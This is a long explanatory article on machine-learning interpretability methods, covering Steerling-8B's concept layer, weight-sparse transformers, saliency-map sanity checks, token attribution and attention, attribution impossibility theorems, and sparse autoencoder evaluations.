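The test has weaknesses. It used a keyword search to judge whether each reply recognized the danger, and the model's replies apparently involved random sampling, so even an irrelevant change could flip an answer. Basu and colleagues also describe the concepts as medical, although only about 8 percent are. Still, the result fits the model's design. The split is exact for one token, but a reply contains many, and each one goes back through the unexplained layers before the model writes the next.

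### How far is it from the frontier?

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8 percent, with scores ranging from 48.2 to 67.3. Steerling-8B's average was about 11 percent lower than theirs, close to the company's figure of roughly 10 percent. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

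The gap was larger after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks and five peer models averaged 45.4 percent. The peers are also old, having come out between 2023 and early 2025. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B solved only 8.5 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Kimi K3 has more than 300 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B.

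Guide Labs argues that the loss in performance from the concept layer would not grow with model size. It trained small models with and without the layer, over a roughly 1,000-fold range of computing power, and reports that the layer shifts the rate of improvement by "a small, fixed" offset. The layer makes up about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters and would make up less than 1 percent of a frontier model's, provided the list of concepts didn't grow.

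But the concept layer changed the rate of improvement, so its effect is not a fixed penalty. In these experiments, the loss (a measure of prediction error) is roughly proportional to computing power raised to a small negative exponent. For ordinary next-token models, adding the concept layer changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070. If those exponents held, a thousandfold increase in computing power would cut the loss by 34 percent without the layer and 38 percent with it, so the interpretable models would eventually have the lower loss.

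Guide Labs thinks its interpretable models' steeper improvement with scale is partly an artifact, because the full list of concepts takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models and holds them back. Steerling-8B's actual loss was 2.72, worse than the company's best forecast of 2.61. The company compared the finished model with other groups' models, not with an otherwise identical model that lacked the concept layer. The results make it less likely that the concept layer hurts performance more as models grow, but they don't establish how much it would hurt a frontier model.

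### Readable wiring at a high price

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the computation itself readable by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

The researchers then looked for the smallest part of a model, called a circuit, that could do a simple task when every unit outside it was frozen at its average value. For the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

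One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. An early MLP block produces two signals at the opening mark. One shows that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention block uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

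Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the inputs that exposed the mistake were not used to find the circuit.

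These explanations go deeper than Steerling-8B's because they follow a computation from input to output. But they cover very narrow tasks, and the researchers took about a day to work through each of three circuits by hand. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that training an interpretable frontier model this way isn't feasible, though they hope to train one at the level of GPT-3.

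Later work supports the claim that the sparse models are more readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. But a single weight can still take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks translating between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. Using sparse models this way may be more practical, but the sparse model then explains a black box instead of replacing it.

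Anyone who needs a frontier model's abilities therefore still has to use a black box. But Rudin told AIhub that black boxes are generally fine when a person can check or correct the output, as when a doctor fixes a computer-drawn outline of an organ.

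## What did the tests of saliency maps show, and do they carry over to text?

Rudin based her complaint about the matching maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on a single photo. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of map more systematically, by changing the model and checking whether the maps changed with it.

They explain the simplest kind of map with a function of two variables:

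f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The gradient of a function measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Here it is the pair of weights, (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and −1, a slight increase in x₁ raises the output, and the same increase in x₂ lowers it a third as much. Changing the weights changes the explanation, as it should. The same idea applies to an image classifier, although its inputs are thousands of pixels instead of two variables and its gradient differs from image to image.

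Other methods modify the gradient:

- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients, which Guide Labs uses on tokens, starts from a baseline such as a black image. It multiplies the average gradient on the way to the real image by the difference between the two.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backward through the network, which produces cleaner-looking pictures.
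- Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, so it marks regions instead of single pixels.

### Random weights and random labels

In the first test, the researchers replaced learned weights with random ones. They randomized the whole network at once, then layer by layer from the output down, and then one layer at a time with the others intact. One of the networks was Inception v3, which recognizes objects in photos, and they randomized it in 17 stages.

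The second test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95 percent of those labels right. It could only do this by memorizing them, and it did no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't explain anything about how images relate to their correct labels.

The researchers compared maps by eye and with three measures. Rank correlation compares how two maps order the pixels by importance, and they computed it with and without the signs of the importance scores. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares local patterns of light and dark. The third measure compares the directions of edges. As a check, they compared real gradient maps with random noise, and every similarity score was close to zero.

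| Method | After randomizing weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | The map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The object stays visible, but the signs change | The object stays visible, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | The map hardly changes | The map changes somewhat but still highlights most of the object |

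Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. They also tried guided backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone x-rays. The map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from that for a network with completely random weights.

The two-variable function helps explain the mixed results in the third row. Suppose the input is (2, 0). Gradient times input gives (6, 0) with weights of 3 and −1, and (−4, 0) with random weights of −2 and 4. The first score changes sign, but a picture that shows only the size of each score highlights the first variable both times, because the second variable's input is zero and so its score is too. In images of handwritten digits, the background is zero, so the digit stays visible whatever the network has learned.

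### Why an edge detector looks convincing

Guided backpropagation maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. People can easily mistake the detector's output for a good explanation, because they expect an explanation of the label "bird" to highlight the bird, and a bird's outline is full of edges.

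To see how this could happen, the researchers analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides a small filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby results were positive. That pattern is the same everywhere across a plain patch of sky, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at an edge. A random filter has the same effect, so the edges in the map come from the network's design, not its training. The researchers suggest only tentatively that this also holds for deeper networks.

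### A different task, a different result

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of images may have decided the outcome. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. A random network's map could highlight it too, and the two maps would then match without any flaw in the method.

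They designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they paired photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and for the trained network it highlighted the espresso. The plain gradient did this as well. These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but they consist of example pictures, so they don't establish that the method is reliable.

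Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomization test also favors noisy methods. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because a new batch of noise never resembles the last. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient on the randomization test but much better when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction.

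The other problem is that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones working. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake in a photo of a golfer, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave it out both before and after randomization. Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer, change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, its output scores still correlated with the original ones. A transformer's residual stream works similarly, so randomizing one block of a language model may also leave much of its behavior intact.

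A failure therefore proves that the maps for those images can't distinguish the trained network from the randomized one. To conclude that the method is at fault, a researcher also has to show that the two networks behave differently enough that their maps should differ. A pass proves even less, because a method that swapped the weights in the two-variable function and reported (w₂, w₁) would pass easily, although it would be wrong whenever the weights differed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

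Researchers still use these tests, including on sparse autoencoders. The result can depend on how they measure the similarity between maps. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing a network's last three layers left one method's maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but a structural similarity (SSIM) of only about 0.5.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model turns each token into a vector, so the gradient has one number for every entry of that vector. Researchers usually add these numbers to get one score per token, often after multiplying each by the matching entry of the vector.

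In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests on BERT, an early transformer that they had trained to judge whether sentences about films were positive. On images, integrated gradients kept the object visible after randomization because the method multiplies gradients by the input. On text, the scores changed completely after randomization, with or without that multiplication. The researchers give two reasons: a token's vector has no outline that could remain visible, and positive and negative entries tend to cancel when added. This suggests that the best-known failure of saliency maps doesn't carry over to text, although they tested only one small classifier on about ten examples.

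Two other families of methods don't need gradients. Removal methods, also called occlusion methods, take out a token and record how the output changes. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, add the tokens one at a time in every possible order and average the change each token makes to the output.

Suppose a model rates "not good" at −2, "good" alone at 2, "not" alone at −1 and an empty text at 0. These numbers are invented.

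| Word | Effect of removing it from "not good" | Change when "not" comes first | Change when "good" comes first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −4 | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| "good" | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The first column of numbers is the full phrase's rating minus the rating without the word. The two methods give opposite signs for "good", but neither is wrong, because removal measures the word's effect in this phrase, while the Shapley value also counts its effect alone. Shapley values always add up to the total change, here −2. They take a lot of computation, because 20 tokens form more than a million subsets, so software has to estimate them from a sample of those subsets.

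### What counts as an absent word?

Word removal and Shapley values both require running the model on text with words missing. Deleting "no" from "The patient has no fever" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "fever" leaves a fragment. Neither text represents a patient record in which one word is unknown.

Researchers therefore often replace the word with a mask token or a vector of zeros, which most language models were not trained on. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), this makes it hard to tell whether the output changed because the model lost information or because the input was unfamiliar. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty for input attributions in general. Guide Labs' masked training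 removes the problem, but only for its own model.

Gradient methods don't remove any of the input, but the usual tests of faithfulness do, which brings the problem back. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring tokens should change the output a lot, and keeping only those tokens should change it little. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) runs both tests on models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, and replaces the removed tokens with vectors of zeros. In the second test, this can replace most of the prompt. An attribution method that also relies on zeroed vectors could do well on such a test because it shares the test's flaw.

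### The dispute over attention

Attention weights look like ready-made token scores because the model already computes them and they add up to one. In two 2019 papers, researchers disagreed about whether these weights explain anything.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. Each network had a single attention layer near the output. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should roughly agree with gradients and removal scores. The average correlation between attention weights and gradients, where 1 means perfect agreement, was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts.

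They also expected different attention weights to produce a different prediction, but they could often find very different weights that left it almost unchanged. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste". The predicted chance that the review was positive stayed at 0.01 under a different set of weights that emphasized "was", though the two words can't both have been mainly responsible for the prediction.

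Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained network had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text while holding the rest of the network fixed. Some of the datasets also barely required attention. On one set of news articles, changing the weights could hardly have made a difference, because giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

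For a fairer test, they trained new networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but for a given change in the predictions, the weights usually differed less from the originals than in the earlier experiment. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore captured something about which words matter. On one of the two medical datasets, however, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals.

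Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They agreed that researchers looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious about attention, since quite different attention weights can produce the same output.

Neither paper tested transformers, but one of Jain and Wallace's explanations applies to them. They suspected that the vector at each position already contained information from other words, so a large weight on the position of "waste" might not be a large weight on the word itself. In simple networks that don't mix words before the attention layer, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that alternative weights were harder to find when training tied each vector more closely to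 its word. A large language model mixes information between positions in every layer, so a single layer's attention map is probably an even worse guide to which words mattered.

Attention weights may still be useful as inputs to an attribution method. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns how to combine them into attributions, and tests it on three models, including a DeepSeek model that reasons in writing before it answers.

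### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the most general negative result, which covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each variable, a variable's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular tool for Shapley values, have both properties.

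A model with one variable shows the problem with completeness. Suppose a bank's model gives a 20 percent chance of approval at the baseline income and a 60 percent chance at an applicant's actual income. Completeness requires the score for income to equal the difference, 0.4. Above the applicant's income, the chance of approval may keep rising in one such model and start to fall in another. Income gets a score of 0.4 in both, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether earning more would help.

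The theorem extends this to models with many variables. For any two ways that a model might behave near an input, there are models that behave in each way and get exactly the same score. Someone who sees only the score can't be sure of doing better than a random guess. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The variable can vary continuously around its current value. The researchers say that a similar proof works for discrete inputs with enough possible values.
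- The baseline includes values outside that neighborhood.
- The possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent these.

This is a statement about worst-case models, which training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method beat guessing on images. The networks were small, and none processed text.

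The "not good" example has the same gap. The Shapley value of "good" is positive, but removing the word would raise the rating from −2 to −1. Anyone who wants to know the effect of removing a word should remove it and run the model again. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on an exact question, then querying the model as often as necessary to answer it. They estimate that reliably checking whether a model uses a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs, even assuming a limit on how fast the output can change.

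*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when inputs are correlated and equally good models use them differently. For example, one film-review classifier might rely mostly on "superb" and another on "great". A single ranking of words by importance can't be faithful to both models unless it leaves the order of those two words unspecified.

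Something like this happens in practice. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) compared classifiers of news texts that had the same training data but different random settings. The classifiers were about equally accurate, but their token scores often differed on texts they labelled the same way. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) studies how this varies between tasks, using 200 models per dataset that differ only in their random seed. The explanations could all be faithful, because the models may use different words. This limit matters to a company that retrains its model and keeps the old explanation, but not to someone explaining a single fixed model.

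### When the output is a long text

Recent papers report steady progress on token attribution for current language models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), for example, reports that its method scored best on all five of its additional measures of faithfulness. But nearly all these measures remove or weaken tokens, so they have the same problem of how to represent an absent word.

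These tests can also favor a method that gives high scores to almost every token, because keeping the high-scoring tokens then keeps most of the prompt, and the output hardly changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method keep the same expected amount. With that correction, some methods found a small set of tokens that was enough for the output, some found a broad set whose removal damaged the output, and others scored many tokens without really selecting any. So there may be no single best method, even for one model.

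A classifier produces one label to explain, but a language model may produce hundreds of tokens. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, there are 500,000 possible scores, one for each pair of prompt token and answer token. HETA's algorithm explains only the first token of the answer. Other methods add up scores over the whole answer, so a word that made one claim more likely and another less likely can end up with a score near zero.

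Removing a word can also make the model write a different answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares methods on six models and seven prompts, avoids this by holding the response fixed and measuring how its probability changes. This keeps the comparison manageable but doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

Each token of the answer also becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a prompt says that Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12. Answer: 7." The final number may depend on the prompt's "3" and "4" only through the "12". If the "7" gets 60 percent of its support from "12" and 40 percent from "5", scores computed only for the prompt's tokens attribute the answer entirely to "5". Splitting the 60 percent for "12" equally between "3" and "4" gives each 30 percent.

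*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the written text in this way. Its graphs connect tokens, not features inside the model. Tracing these links gave more faithful scores than attributing the answer directly to the prompt in all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11 percent on average. On mathematical problems, the average gain was 16 percent across four models. Ignoring the intermediate text therefore loses information, although these tests also alter the prompt.

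Long answers often contain facts that the model learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scored sentences in the prompt by how much they influenced generated biographies. Removing the highest-scoring sentences had a limited effect with every method, because the model could write something plausible from memory. A small effect may therefore mean that the method chose the wrong sentences, or that it chose the right ones and the model filled in what was missing. Input attributions can't show when a fact came from memory, because they only divide credit among the parts of the prompt.

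## Do sparse-autoencoder features describe what the model has learned?

Unlike input attribution methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the model's activations into features, which people then label. The SAE is a second network, so Rudin's objections to surrogate models are relevant. It may reconstruct the activations imperfectly, or reconstruct them well from features the model itself does not use.

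### From an activation to a few features

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers z, one for each feature, and the decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the activation. The standard formulas, which appear with other letters in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), are

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c.

E and D are matrices of weights, and b and c are fixed offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ sets most of the encoder's scores to zero. A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero, a JumpReLU SAE does the same to scores below a threshold learned for each feature, and a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest scores. BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a whole batch of tokens.

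Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the SAE for activating many features strongly, and λ sets the size of the penalty. TopK SAEs can drop the second term because they already limit the number of active features.

In this invented example, an activation is (2, 4) and the SAE has three features. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder and decoder use the same directions and have no offsets.

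| Feature | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 4 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 |

A TopK SAE with k = 1 keeps only C. The decoder returns 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52), so the reconstruction error is (−0.64, 0.48). Its squared length is 0.64, or 3.2 percent of the activation's squared length of 20.

Using A and B together would reproduce the activation exactly, with a loss of 6λ under the formula above. Using C alone gives a loss of 0.64 + 4.4λ, which is lower whenever λ is greater than 0.4. This calculation does not include how the language model uses the activation. Training an SAE produces short, accurate descriptions of activations, and researchers have to find out separately whether the model uses the same pieces.

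Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers from Google's Gemma 2 2B, often with about 160 features active per token. Frontier models may need far more features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) suggested that faithfully representing the state of a model like GPT-4 would take a large number, because the model can do so many things.

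### How features get their labels

Researchers usually have another language model label the features, because 73,728 are too many to label by hand. Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages in which a feature was especially active and asked for a short description of the feature. They then gave the description and 100 new passages to a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini. The feature was active in half of these passages, and the copy had to guess which ones. The description's score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

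This method is called detection scoring. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, the language model predicts how active the feature is on each token.

All three methods test whether a label predicts when a feature is active, but not what the feature does to the model's output. A feature labeled "deception" could score well because it is active on text about lying, even if changing it has no effect on whether the model lies.

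### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers usually measure an SAE's fidelity by its explained variance:

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

Like Rudin's surrogate that agrees with a black box 90 percent of the time, an SAE can score well overall and still miss something important. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces one such failure to massive activations, a few enormous values that many language models produce at certain positions, often regardless of the text. These values can put nearly all the variance in a single direction. If that direction accounts for 99 percent of the variance, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains 99.67 percent of the total.

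In Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, standard SAEs missed 12 to 33 percent of this remaining variance.

A more direct test is to replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run. If the SAE has captured everything that later layers need, the model's predictions should stay the same, but they get worse. Delisle and Tan reduced the damage by up to 44 percent by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. Better training can therefore avoid some of the damage.

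*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the reconstruction error of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15 to 72 percent between SAEs, so the error is not only noise. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

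The predictable part of the SAE's error probably includes features that the SAE has not learned yet. The unpredictable part may be different in kind, because new SAEs trained on it reconstructed it less well and the features they found were less interpretable. In the middle layers that the researchers examined most closely, the amount of unpredictable error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. A larger SAE may therefore never remove it.

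Both parts worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size. Earlier work that Engels and colleagues discuss had found that SAE errors did more damage than random changes of the same size. Later studies compared SAE errors with a more realistic change, a shift in the direction from one real activation to another, and found no such difference. This fits the view that SAE errors contain information the model uses.

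Researchers who ablate a feature often add the reconstruction error back so that only the feature changes. This makes the experiment cleaner, but the unexplained error still influences the output without a label, like the residual in Steerling-8B.

Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily lead to better explanations of behavior either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B and measured how well the separate effects of features predicted their combined effect. In three tasks, the correlation between an SAE's reconstruction error and mistakes about the direction of the combined effect was between −0.11 and −0.01, so knowing which SAE reconstructed a prompt better was almost no help in judging its predictions.

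### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the randomization test of saliency maps to ask whether label scores would expose a network that had never learned anything. They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of random network:

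- one with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each grid of trained weights
- one with the same replacements, except that it kept the trained tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores
- the original network as it was before training began.

They also included a control they expected to fail. It used the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so even the word "the" had no consistent representation.

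For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features, had Llama 3.1 70B write labels, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also similar for the trained and random networks in many settings. The gap in label scores was wider in the smallest models, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* had earlier found that label scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. The test therefore became less informative as the models grew.

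The reason is probably that a random network still carries information about its input. Suppose an activation is the sum of two features, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, and a layer multiplies it by a random grid of weights W. Then

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂).

The directions have changed, but the strengths z₁ and z₂ are the same, and an SAE can still find them. Real layers do more than simple multiplication, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this kind of structure and may even strengthen it.

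The features found in random networks often responded to single words. One responded to "tasks", whether the text was about cryptocurrency or mitochondria. Another responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic label for the "Stark" feature described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which shows that such labels can badly miss an obvious pattern.

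These features may still accurately describe the random networks, which do pass on the identity of each token. As Yona and Greenfeld argued about saliency maps, a match between results for trained and random networks need not mean the method is flawed. The results of Heap and colleagues therefore show that a high average label score is not evidence that the model learned the features in training, but they don't show that SAE features are meaningless.

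Trained and random networks can also differ in ways that averages don't show. The researchers measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, but in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model were active on many different tokens and also had labels that scored well. Those features are better candidates for something learned, such as a concept expressed in several ways. But responding to many tokens doesn't by itself make a feature abstract, since the control's meaningless features did too.

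Other methods can pass this kind of check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the dimensions of a model's activations, without training an SAE. When the same procedure ran on random versions of three models, none of 175 candidates reached the required score in two of them, and 11 did in the third. The remaining signal came from similarities between token vectors that persisted through the random layers.

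### What if the true features are known?

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. In the more realistic version of the experiment, some directions were active about 20,000 times as often as others. The researchers gave each SAE the right dictionary size and the right number of active features, then counted how many of the true directions it found.

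The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the true features while explaining 71 percent of the variance. The later conference abstract limits that finding to three of the four SAE designs, which recovered 7 to 9 percent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

Most of this gap arises because some features appear much more often than others. With the frequencies in the experiment, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all appearances, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while ignoring the rest. This is still a problem for anyone looking for a rare feature. A feature that is active only when a model is planning to deceive someone, for instance, would contribute very little to the variance, so an SAE could miss it.

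When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Differences in frequency can't explain this result. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, so the problem was solvable. The other designs had found different directions that also gave a fairly good reconstruction.

### Random directions in a trained model

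Korznikov and colleagues next examined how much an SAE's test scores depend on learning the right directions. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on real language models. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values. Another let each direction move only slightly from its random start. The third kept the encoder's weights random, so chance largely determined when each feature was active.

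They also ran two other tests. In probing, they picked the single feature that best separated two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified new examples. In causal editing, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model answer that Paris is in Japan but leaves its other answers about the city unchanged, such as that people there speak French.

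The following results are averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single version of the restricted SAE matched the trained SAE on all three measures. The paper's abstract reports that restricted SAEs match trained ones on label scores (0.87 for restricted, 0.90 for trained), probing (0.69 and 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 and 0.72), but the probing and editing figures come from different restricted versions. The version that did best on probing did worst on editing.

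The most successful version also had more freedom than its description suggests. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still move the directions a great deal closer to a target. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 reduced explained variance to 0.69, the probing score to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

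The high label scores are also less surprising than they look, because a label's score depends only on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and in two of the three restricted versions it could learn freely. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20, so training does help. But a score of 0.72 on causal editing means little if an SAE with nearly random directions scores 0.73. Other researchers can easily check their own results against the proposed baselines. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

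### A different seed, a different dictionary

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If SAEs found the model's own features, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in the seed, then matched the features of one with those of the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The share was 42 percent in Pythia 160M and 30 percent in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had about 131,000 features each.

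The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in each still had no match in any of the others. Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but the closest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A dictionary with good labels may therefore still be incomplete, because another run may find equally sensible features that it missed.

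Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappear across training runs. Using decoder directions alone, they found that about 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Much longer training reduced the second group to about 8 percent, but further training did not reduce it more.

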